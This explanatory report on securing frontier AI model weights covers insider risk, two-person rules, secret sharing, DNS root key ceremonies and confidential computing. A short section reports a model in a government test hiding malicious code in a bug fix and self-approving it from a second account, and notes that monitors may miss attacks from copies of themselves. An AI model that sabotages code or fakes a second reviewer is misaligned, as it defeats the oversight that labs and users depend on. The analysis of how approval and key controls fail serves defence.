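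California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026 and doesn't prescribe who must approve a release. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so if the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, he can decide alone without violating it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy this law, refers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who approves a deployment.

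The law does more for people who know that something is wrong. A lab may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. They can report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director, the lab doesn't have to share it with that person, so a complaint about the chief executive can reach the directors without going through him.

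Small changes in people's willingness to report misconduct can have a large effect on the chance that someone does. Suppose ten employees know that someone has falsified a test report, and each decides independently whether to come forward. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 40%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 20%, the chance that at least one comes forward rises to 89%.

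The protection covers only staff whose work is managing these risks, so an ordinary engineer who happens to find a falsified result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Embedded assessors may be the most likely to find such a result, but they are probably not covered either, because they are not the lab's employees. A quarterly report to the directors could also arrive two months after the release.

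OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories agree to assign responsibility within the company for severe risks, to let independent evaluators test many of their models, and to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI also agrees to record the conditions under which its justification for a model might no longer hold, which gives a sceptical reader something specific to check.

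For Europe, OpenAI leaves oversight of these risks to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. A parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, so it would be unwise to count them as independent overseers, even if they could refuse to offer a model in the EU. The European Commission also holds a right to halt, and no lab appoints the people who exercise it. The Commission has had enforcement powers over such models since August 2026, and it can order a company to restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the European market. But these powers apply only in Europe and are generally used after a release, which is too late if the weights are public.

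## Does requiring two people protect a lab from its own staff?

Anyone who can copy a model's weights alone can bypass every step of the release process. The standard defence is the two-person rule, under which nobody can take a sensitive action alone. It should stop most lone thieves if few people are eligible to take such actions and the second person checks what the first is doing. A large lab may struggle to meet either condition.

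The digital form of the rule is multi-party authorisation. Nobody has standing access to the sensitive system. To get in, an engineer files a request with a reason, a colleague approves it, and the access expires after an hour or so. Someone who steals the engineer's password will usually find no open access, so they still have to persuade the colleague to approve a request.

A colleague who approves an hour of access for an engineer usually doesn't watch what happens during it. The engineer could get approval to fix a storage fault and then copy files. The lab could instead require the colleague to approve the exact commands and have a machine run them. That suits routine jobs, such as moving a model to a new data centre, but it would be very frustrating for someone tracking down an unfamiliar fault.

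### Any two out of two hundred

A two-person rule can require two particular people or accept any two members of a pool. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still names the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer for release decisions. Access to weights usually needs a pool, because two particular people won't always be available.

The capture number is two in both cases, but the risk is very different. Suppose each eligible person independently has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of being compromised. In a pool of n people, the chance that at least two are compromised is 1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1), where p is 0.005.

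| Eligible staff | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.0025% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.45% |
| 200 | 63% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% |

The risk grows much faster than the pool because 20 people form 190 possible pairs and 200 people form 19,900. Requiring more signatures is a poor substitute for a smaller pool. With 200 eligible staff, requiring three people instead of two still leaves an 8% chance that at least three are compromised. The lab would have to require five to bring the risk below that of requiring two from a pool of 20.

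A lab could also let all 200 request access but allow only 20 of them to approve it. A conspiracy then needs a compromised requester and at least one compromised approver, and the chance that the lab has such a pair is about 6%. This greatly reduces the risk without stopping anyone from working, though the 20 approvers will be busy.

A theft also requires the two compromised people to find each other, so the 26% is not the chance of a theft. An engineer who sounds out colleagues at random will almost certainly approach an honest one first. The figure is a better estimate if a foreign intelligence service has recruited both people and can introduce them. Insiders also recruit people they already trust. John Walker, an American naval officer who sold codes to the Soviet Union for years, recruited a friend, his brother and his son.

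A compromised engineer may not need an accomplice, though. If an honest colleague would approve a bad request half the time, a pool of 200 engineers has at least a 32% chance of containing a compromised one whose first bad request is approved. That is higher than the risk from conspiracy. Getting approval is even easier if engineers can choose their own approver. If one person in twenty approves every request without reading it, the pool contains about ten such people, and their colleagues probably know who they are.

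Both problems shrink if the system picks the approver at random, as with a randomly drawn panel. Two conspirators in a pool of 200 would then be matched in one request out of 199 on average, and a lone thief would reach a careless approver in one out of 20. Repeated attempts again weaken the protection, since 14 requests would give the thief better than even odds of reaching a careless approver at least once. The lab should therefore treat a run of refused or withdrawn requests as a warning.

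### Bombers and spies

The US Air Force applies a stricter version of the rule, called the two-person concept, to nuclear weapons. Two authorised people must be present, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. In Minuteman launch centres, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. No complete American nuclear weapon is known to have been stolen, although guards, vetting and coded locks are part of the reason.

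The rule works less well when everyone assumes that somebody else has checked. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the usual guard for nuclear weapons and flew to Louisiana the next day. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. Staff had skipped required checks at several stages, and a crew member who inspected the missiles before take-off looked only at the side with the dummies.

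The Minot accident illustrates how a series of checks can shrink to one. If four people each catch a mistake 90% of the time and work independently, all four miss it once in 10,000 times, but if the last three trust the first, they miss it once in ten. However, nobody at Minot was trying to steal anything, and a single accident can't establish how often such checks fail.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, adopted a two-person rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered its computers, copied a vast number of secret files. Its director, Keith Alexander, announced the rule in June 2013 and said two months later that he would also cut the number of system administrators, then about 1,000, by 90%. At the 0.5% rate assumed above, there is a 96% chance that at least two of 1,000 administrators are compromised, enough to satisfy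 a two-person rule. With 100 administrators, the chance is 9%. Cutting the number of administrators may therefore have been the more valuable reform.

The NSA's two-person rule was also hard to carry out. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access and did not consistently lock its server racks. The audit examined whether the NSA had adopted the controls, and much of it remains secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule has stopped anyone.

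Snowden may also have used deception. According to a 2014 NSA memo to Congress, a colleague typed his password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and Snowden captured it without the colleague's knowledge. Snowden has denied tricking his co-workers. If the memo is right, he obtained a second person's access without that person knowingly helping him.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, draws ten lessons from cases of insider crime. Two bear directly on a two-person rule, that organisations should not assume conspiracies are impossible and should not assume staff follow the security rules. In one database they cite, conspiracies made up about a tenth of the crimes. That share would probably be higher under a two-person rule, because a thief who could have acted alone would need a partner. Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something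 had gone wrong, so the cases are useful for understanding how protection fails but are poor evidence of how often it does.

### Approving without looking

The best evidence on how often the second person checks comes from hospitals. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, followed nurses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check about 3,500 of the doses they observed, and the second nurse did so independently for about 1% of them. In most of the others, the first nurse had already told the second what answer to expect, and these checks were not associated with significantly fewer errors than checks by one nurse.

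These nurses knew that researchers were watching, so ordinary practice may be worse. An access request resembles a primed check, because the approver reads the requester's account of why the request is fine. A lab could have the approver look up the fault report before reading the request.

People also get worse at noticing things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, much as airport staff screen luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Presumably far fewer than one in a hundred access requests are malicious.

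Reviewers who read code carefully can still miss vulnerabilities. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to search a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Each developer found 2.3 on average, and nobody found all seven. They were freelancers unfamiliar with the code, but they had been told to look for security flaws. An engineer approving a colleague's change may only be checking that it works.

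In 2026, automated monitors at Anthropic flagged faulty training environments, the tasks on which a model practises. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

A lab can fairly easily measure how often its approvers pass bad requests. Its security team could slip fake requests with an obvious fault into the queue, as airports insert images of guns into baggage scans. If approvers pass 20 out of 100, the lab can roughly estimate that a real thief would succeed 20% of the time. Seeing bad requests more often might also make approvers better at spotting them.

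### What the labs have promised

In 2023, Anthropic called for two-party control over every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have persistent access to critical systems. Staff would instead ask a co-worker for time-limited access and give a business justification. Anthropic argued that even new labs without large resources could do this.

Anthropic's plans of October 2024 added a prompt on a hardware security device and mandatory review of production code. The code review matters because someone who can quietly alter the permission system doesn't need anyone's approval. By February 2026, Anthropic listed a second employee's approval for access to weights among its ten main security controls. In August, however, three years after calling for no standing access, it was still "reducing" the number of human and automated accounts with standing access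 to systems that contain weights or customer data.

There may be other exceptions. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in its August risk report without saying which six (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Hiding weaknesses from thieves is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from calculating the risk. They would need to know how many people can approve a request, whether requesters choose their approver, and how often approvers refuse.

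OpenAI's public promises are similar but less detailed. In a 2024 description of its research computers, it said that access to storage containing sensitive weights required approval from several parties. A few months later, OpenAI (2025) reported "significant investments" in safeguards against insider threats, including for unreleased weights, but spending is weak evidence of how well a lab's controls work.

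Both labs' promises are easier to judge against the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024). Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
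| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | $1 billion |

The levels draw heavily on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Only two of the experts specialised in insider threats, so the levels may be less reliable for insiders than for hackers.

RAND also points out that most people who use a model don't need to read its weights. A lab can give them an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it, which leaves far fewer people who could copy the weights. The size of the weights also makes theft harder, because moving terabytes takes time and someone may notice. A model's design is much smaller, and an engineer could memorize it and leave with it no matter how many approvers the lab requires.

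*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which should include protection against insiders. That rating seems high for Anthropic, which doesn't claim to be protected against the insiders best placed to steal its weights.

### The insiders left out

In May 2025 Anthropic changed ASL-3, its security standard for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it was meant to protect against. The new version excluded every "sophisticated" insider, which it defined as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the standard.

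Anthropic therefore promised no particular level of protection against the people whom multi-party authorisation is supposed to restrain, although it kept the control.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, the weapons threat depends on many people using a model without safeguards, which Anthropic thought more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. Second, the threat from models that automate AI research came mainly from sabotage by the models themselves. The first argument has a gap, because a single employee who published stolen weights would give everyone a copy without safeguards. Having few employees who could steal the weights makes this less likely but doesn't reduce the harm if it happens.

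Anthropic had still promised to resist corporate espionage teams, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that these include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. With an executive's support, such a team might get physical access to the machines. Defenders of the cloud companies replied that the companies' hardware prevents even the most privileged staff from reading customers' data. Critics doubted that the hardware would withstand someone with unlimited time alone with the machine.

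Much of the argument was about who counts as an insider. The excluded group was perhaps 50 to 100 people on a narrow reading, and a critic estimated it at 2,000 to 3,000 on a broader one. If everyone in the group could approve everyone else's requests, the chance of at least two compromised people would be between 3% and 9% on the narrow reading and over 99.9% on the broad one. Cloud staff probably can't approve Anthropic's requests, so the second figure overstates the risk from conspiracy. But a security promise is hard to assess if its exception might cover anywhere from 50 to 3,000 people.

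The 2026 policy does not close the gap. It replaced the old standard's fixed requirements with more general goals, but Anthropic's risk report that February still put sophisticated insiders, defined almost as before, out of scope. Anthropic's reason had changed. In 2025 it held that the threat did not warrant such protection, while in 2026 it wrote that defending against these insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets this bar.

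The new policy adds a recommendation for the whole industry. Once AI can largely automate AI research, a developer should make a strong case that even insiders with the greatest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The controls should bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". As with the responsible scaling officer, a second signer adds little protection if the chief executive can dismiss them.

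Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation on its own. Its promise to delay development until it can make a case along those lines applies only if it clearly leads every competitor. It also promises to match its competitors' precautions if all of them have strong ones. Its published safety goals set a target of January 2027 for using AI to search company records for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and July 2027 for a broad strengthening of security. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, before the second target.

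Even a perfect two-person rule for the weights would leave other routes to a powerful model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors did not need a colleague's approval because they could use the model without copying anything. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip.

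### When the same model writes and reviews

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). An engineer may submit a change that Claude wrote, and a colleague may ask Claude whether it is safe before approving it. The change is then recorded under two people's names, though possibly neither has read it closely.

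Whether this is worse than ordinary review depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a person reading unaided catches 30% of hidden flaws, and a person who asks the model catches 90%, unless the model planted the flaw or somebody has altered the model to ignore it. These rates are invented, and the table assumes that different kinds of reader err independently.

| How the two people review | Chance of catching an ordinary flaw | Chance of catching one the model hides |
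|---|---|---|
| Both read unaided | 51% | 51% |
| Both ask the same model | 90% | 0% |
| One asks the model, one reads unaided | 93% | 30% |

Two people who rely on Claude do much better than two tired engineers against a human thief or an honest mistake. They also do better overall unless the model hides more than about 43% of the dangerous flaws. But they would provide no real check on a model acting to weaken the lab's controls. The best compromise is to have one of the two read unaided, which works just as well against ordinary flaws and keeps some protection against the model.

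Anthropic has tested Claude as a monitor of AI agents' actions. In its February report, the monitor flagged 91% of 187 synthetic attacks and did better on three smaller sets. These are good results, but older Claude models generated some of the test material, and a monitor may do worse against a copy of itself that can predict which attacks it tends to miss.

An AI agent can also pretend to be the second person. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and removed its usual safeguards. In one run, the model tried to add malicious code to a real software project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix. It then approved the change from a second account it controlled, as ai.rud.is recounts. Any rule that counts accounts instead of people has the same weakness, although this project was not one of Anthropic's own systems.

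Labs can make this harder by requiring each approver to touch a hardware key, which an agent can't do. An agent that controlled the approver's computer could still wait for a real request and change what the screen displayed, as the thieves did at Bybit. The key therefore needs its own display that describes the request in terms a person can understand. Automated accounts should not be able to approve access to weights.

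AI now writes so much of a lab's code that people could not read it all unaided. They could read the small part that controls permissions, stores weights and runs the monitors, where a hidden flaw would do the most damage. To help review the rest, the lab could add a model from another developer, as a committee could for its briefings. Sending code to a rival would be risky, but the lab could download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines.

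## How should the keys to model weights be divided?

A lab that encrypts its stored weights should divide the key so that no person, and preferably no single organisation, can use it alone. For a backup copy, a sensible starting point is to split the key among five holders, three of them from outside the company, and require any three of the five to decrypt the weights. But a lab must decrypt a model to run it, and anyone who controls the machines it runs on may be able to copy the weights without the key holders' approval.

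Encryption scrambles the weights into data that looks random, and only the right key can restore them. A typical key is 256 bits long, which allows about 10^77 possibilities, so a thief who copies only the encrypted file can't feasibly guess it. The key is short enough to write on a slip of paper, even though the weights may fill terabytes, and anyone who has both the key and the encrypted file can recover the weights.

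At most companies, a key service stores the key and decrypts files for any account on an approved list, so nobody sees the key. An engineer who can edit that list can therefore get the weights just as someone holding the key could.

### Splitting a secret

An accident can destroy a key if only one person has a copy, but giving copies to five people lets a thief get the key by robbing any one of them. Ordinary locks can address both risks, but the arrangement is very cumbersome. If eleven scientists wanted a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

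In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) replaced the locks with a line on a graph. Determining a straight line takes at least two points, so the lab can hide the secret where the line crosses the vertical axis and give each holder one point on the line.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 10. The lab picks a random slope, say 3, and gives each holder the value of the line 7 + 3x, where x is the holder's number. Holder 1 receives 7 + 3 = 10. Holder 2 receives 7 + 6 = 13, which becomes 2, and holder 3 receives 7 + 9 = 16, which becomes 5. The lab then destroys the original 7. Any two holders can use their values to work out the slope and then the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0.

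| Holders who meet | Slope | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − (2 × 3) = −4, which is 7 |
| 1 and 3 | (5 − 10) ÷ 2 = 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 10. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the lab chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. Holder 1 knows no more about the secret than a stranger does, and a faster computer would not help. A real key works the same way, with a much larger prime in place of 11. A higher threshold needs a curve instead of a line. For example, a 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

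Shamir recommended 2k − 1 shares for a threshold of k, which again makes the threshold a bare majority. Under a 3-of-5 rule, if a fire destroys two shares and a thief copies two of the other three, the owner can still recover the key and the thief cannot. The rule tolerates problems with four of the five shares in this case, while the formula for votes tolerates only two compromised members, because the owner can still use a copied share but a bribed holder may refuse to use theirs.

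A bribed holder can also hand in a false share. If holder 2 reports a share of 3 instead of 2, holders 1 and 2 will calculate the secret as 6. That key won't open the file, so they will know something is wrong, though not who lied. With all three present, they can try the other pairs. Even a 5-of-9 rule has only 126 groups of five, which a computer can check almost instantly.

Shamir also suggested giving important people more shares. In his example, a company needs three shares to sign a cheque, and its president holds three, so the president can sign alone. The threshold is three but the capture number is one, so a lab should count how many people it takes to reach the threshold rather than how many shares.

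### Keeping the key in pieces

In Shamir's example, a device reads three executives' cards, assembles the signing key, signs a cheque and destroys the key. He argued that the device needs no protection against inspection, because it contains no secret between uses. But someone who alters the device before the executives next use it can make it keep a copy of the key, and so obtain the whole key without corrupting any executive.

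Threshold signatures avoid this by never assembling the key in one place. In the line from the example, the secret for holders 1 and 2 equals twice the first share minus the second (20 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11). Suppose signing the number 4 meant multiplying it by the secret, which gives 28, or 6. Holder 1 calculates 4 × 2 × 10 = 80, which is 3. Holder 2 calculates 4 × −2 = −8, which is also 3. Adding these gives 6, the correct signature, and neither holder has revealed a share or learned the secret.

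This toy version is insecure because anyone who sees holder 1's result can divide it by 8 to get the share. In real schemes, such as FROST (Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg, 2020), each holder masks their part with a fresh random number, and the arithmetic makes it infeasible to recover the key from the signature.

A lab could use a threshold signature to authorise loading a particular model onto particular servers, but the signature would not decrypt the weights. A related technique, threshold decryption, lets the holders of the key shares jointly unlock the key to the weights, but the machine that decrypts them must still hold that key in memory.

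Hardware security modules are more common. These tamper-resistant devices store a key and use it only when enough holders present their cards. They are easier for the holders, but the whole key is in the device, so a flaw in the module could let someone bypass the quorum.

Shares can also leak one at a time over several years, which is how a mobile adversary would collect them. Shamir's remedy is to draw a new line through the same secret. Suppose the three holders add the line 2x to the old one, so that holder 1 adds 2 to their share, holder 2 adds 4 and holder 3 adds 6. Their new shares are 1, 6 and 0, which lie on the line 7 + 5x. The secret is still 7, and nobody had to reveal it. A thief who stole holder 1's old share, 10, and now steals holder 2's new one, 6, will calculate the secret as 3. (In practice every holder contributes a random line, so that no one person chooses the change.)

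Renewal works only if the holders destroy their old shares. It also comes too late if the thief already has enough shares from the same period. The lab then has to change the key and encrypt the weights again, but this doesn't protect any encrypted copy the thief has already taken.

### The keys to the internet's root

The longest public record of a divided key comes from the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. Since 2010, digital signatures have let computers check that the system's answers are genuine, and the chain of signatures starts from one key. The IANA team at ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, manages this key.

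The DNS root zone's key-signing key is stored in hardware modules at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside "crypto officers" to activate a module, and each site has its own seven. Another seven people hold shares of the key that decrypts the backups.

| Holders | Rule | Capture number | Blocking number |
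|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in California | 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Officers in Virginia | 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Backup holders | 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |

Either site can do the work, so five officers at each site, ten in all, would have to refuse to stop it. The spare holders matter because the officers travel from around the world to a signing ceremony about four times a year.

According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), the lock on a safe in California jammed in February 2020, just before a ceremony, while contractors were trying to replace it because its manufacturer was discontinuing the model. A locksmith expected to drill through in a few hours but took two days. Three officers, exactly the number required, were able to postpone their flights. IANA (2020) recorded a four-day delay and listed "maintaining quorum" among its concerns.

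The pandemic then kept almost everyone at home, so for the April ceremony four officers sent their credentials to four surrogates near Los Angeles, according to ICANN's *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (2020). Because the surrogates were ICANN employees, ICANN temporarily held enough credentials to act without the officers who were supposed to check it. Replying on a mailing list to an earlier version of the plan, Myasoedov (2020) warned that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the model. ICANN streamed the ceremony online and had the officers follow it remotely, which made secret misuse harder but did not restore their veto.

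The seven people in the room also produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, as ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains. That was prudent, but it further weakened the officers. Each signature can be valid for at most 21 days, so if the officers refuse to meet, the stock eventually runs out and computers that check signatures start rejecting the answers. With nine months of signatures in stock, that can take up to nine months.

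A year later a backup holder, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died. He had kept his share in a secret place, as he was supposed to, and his family did not know where. Kim Davies, who leads the IANA team, described the search in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021). It took months to identify the probable bank branch in New York and get access. Kaminsky's family then flew there and had the deposit box drilled. The share was still in the sealed bag he had received in 2010.

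The other six holders could still have recovered the key, since the policy requires five (Davies put the number at four). But the search exposed other weaknesses. IANA had no emergency contacts for its holders. It asked them every year to confirm that they still had their shares, but had not tested the cards since 2010. The encrypted backups were also in the same buildings as the modules, so Davies could think of few disasters that would destroy every module and spare the backups. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists new cards for the backup holders in April 2024.

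If too few officers can attend and the signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells staff to film themselves and drill open the deposit boxes. The officers keep only the metal keys to these boxes, and the cards stay inside, at the site. IANA's policy sets the PIN on every card to 11223344 and publishes it. Staff who control the building could therefore use the root key without any officer, though they would leave drilled boxes behind. A lab that wants its outside holders to have a real veto should let them keep their shares off site.

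Replacing the root key takes even longer than using it. IANA generated the current key in April 2024, and JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that it began signing on 11 October 2026. ICANN is due to revoke the old one in January 2027. The wait is needed because computers all over the world need to have the new key first. A lab can change the key to its weights much faster, since only its own systems and perhaps its cloud suppliers depend on it.

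### An election nobody could count

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the world's leading experts on secret sharing, could not read the result of its own election because a trustee lost his key. The association used Helios, an online system that keeps votes encrypted until trustees jointly decrypt the result. The election had three trustees, and all three had to take part in the decryption. The association's announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

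Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* noted that the trustee was Moti Yung. Yung and Rafail Ostrovsky introduced the mobile adversary, so the problem was not a lack of expertise. The 3-of-3 rule had a capture number of three, which kept any two trustees from secretly reading the votes, but a blocking number of one. heise online's *WTF* observed that the cryptographers apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

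The association held the election again. Turner reports on the news site DIGIT that Yung resigned as a trustee, Michel Abdalla replaced him, and the association adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures. Suppose, for illustration, that each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key and a 1% chance of being corrupt. The new rule cuts the chance of a lockout from 5.9% to 0.12%, but raises the chance that enough trustees are corrupt to read the votes from one in a million to about one in 3,400. That seems a good trade for an election among colleagues.

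An election can be rerun, but a lab that loses the only key to its only copy of a model has to repeat the training run, which might cost hundreds of millions of dollars and would not produce an identical model. The association could easily have found its mistake beforehand by having each trustee decrypt a test ballot just before voting opened, which would have exposed any key already missing. A lab can run the same test with a small encrypted file.

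### Weights in use

Dividing the key protects backups, stolen disks and idle copies, and it gives the holders a say in where the model is loaded, but it doesn't protect a model that is already running. Suppose five careful holders approve loading a model onto a thousand servers. Each server that runs the model then has at least part of it unencrypted in memory, and an administrator who controls those servers can copy the weights without asking any of the holders.

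Someone who can change the software that checks for a three-signature quorum can make it accept requests with no valid signatures. The key holders may also sign a request they didn't intend to approve, as Bybit's signers did when a false screen deceived them, or fail to revoke an old permission, as happened at Ronin.

Confidential computing narrows the gap by having the processor encrypt a program's memory, so that even the machine's administrator cannot normally read it. When the program starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs a report containing it, a step called attestation. The key service sends the key only if the fingerprint is on an approved list. Nvidia has offered a version for its AI chips since the H100 generation.

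In 2024, OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach the chip and allowing only authorised chips to decrypt them. *Confidential Inference Systems*, published by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025, examines designs of this kind for protecting both users' data and model weights. With these designs, key holders no longer have to trust everyone who runs the servers. They can approve a fingerprint once, and the hardware applies their decision every time a server restarts.

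Security researchers soon showed how much this depends on the hardware. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that places a home-made device between a server's processor and its memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000. By watching the encrypted traffic, the team recovered private keys from protected programs on AMD servers and attestation keys, which sign attestation reports, from Intel servers. With an attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, and the key service will send it the key to the weights. The team also showed that forged reports could undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

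TEE.fail requires physical access to a server, but other flaws do not. StackWarp, which researchers at the German institute CISPA published in January 2026, let someone who controlled an AMD server interfere with programs inside its protected area and recover a private key from one. In February, Google and Intel reported that their joint review of Intel's version of the technology had found five vulnerabilities, one of which could have exposed everything in a protected program's memory while the program moved between machines. AMD and Intel issued fixes, so a lab that installs updates promptly is left mainly with physical attacks and flaws nobody has reported yet.

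That is still a large improvement. Suppose confidential computing reduces the people who could steal the weights on their own from 200 administrators to 20 technicians with physical access to the machines. At the same invented rate of 0.5% per person as for the two-person rule, the chance that at least one of them is compromised falls from 63% to 9.5%. The lab can then focus its cameras and locked racks on those 20.

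The approved software could still contain a hidden instruction to send the weights elsewhere. Attestation would not catch this, because it only confirms that the server is running the approved program. Someone therefore has to read the program before the holders approve it, but if a lab changes its software every day, the holders will soon sign without looking. A small loading program that handles the key and rarely changes would be much easier to check. Research and training are harder to secure than serving a finished model, because researchers change their code constantly and often need to examine the weights.

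### How many holders, and who?

The table compares four designs on the assumption that each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The last two columns give the chance that enough holders answer an urgent call, first if each answers 80% of the time and then if each answers 30% of the time, as might happen at night.

| Design | Capture number | Blocking number | Risk of capture | Enough answer (80% each) | Enough answer (30% each) |
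|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.73% | 90% | 22% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 94% | 16% |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 | 0.003% | 98% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 insiders and 2 of 3 outsiders | 4 | 2 | 0.005% | 80% | 5% |

A majority of a larger group is easier to assemble when most members are reachable and harder when most are not. The 5-of-9 rule is therefore the fastest design in theory on an ordinary afternoon, but it is slower than 2-of-3 or 3-of-5 in the middle of the night. Paying holders to take turns on call would probably save more time than changing the threshold.

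The 5-of-9 rule also looks far safer than 3-of-5, but most of that advantage disappears if even a tenth of compromises have a shared cause. Under 5-of-9, the lab has four more people to train, test and replace.

Where the holders work matters as much as how many there are. Under a 2-of-3 rule with two insiders, a chief executive who can pressure both employees can decrypt the weights without any outsider. Under a 3-of-5 rule with two insiders, or a 5-of-9 rule with four, the company must persuade at least one outsider. The outsiders then hold enough shares to decrypt the weights without the company, but they would also need a copy of the encrypted file, which the company keeps.

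The last design requires both groups to agree. The lab splits the key into two random parts that add up to it (7 might become 4 and 3), and divides one part among three insiders and the other among three outsiders. Neither group can open the file alone, even if all three of its members are corrupt. However, any two members of either group can block access, and if each holder has a 5% chance of losing a share, the chance of a permanent lockout is 1.4%, compared with 0.12% under 3-of-5. The added risk of lockout seems worth accepting for a model that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands, provided that the lab tests the shares often.

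Outside holders might include a law firm, a university and a public body. Putting them in different countries makes it harder for one government to coerce them all, but they may then be unable to meet. The root key's officers were spread around the world for much the same reason, and in 2020 travel restrictions stopped them from meeting. Holders who can use their shares remotely avoid that problem, but each needs a secure device that shows exactly what they are approving.

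Steve Crocker, a former chairman of ICANN, suggested at the 2021 workshop that designers should decide what risks they are willing to accept and calculate the numbers from those. He mentioned one in a million for collusion and one in 10,000 for too many absences as possible targets. When he tried such a calculation for a simple k-of-n group, the numbers had to be "enormously bigger" than the usual seven. If each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being absent, the smallest group that meets both targets has 15 members, eight of whom must approve. A group of any size would miss the collusion target if a shared cause of corruption were more likely than one in a million.

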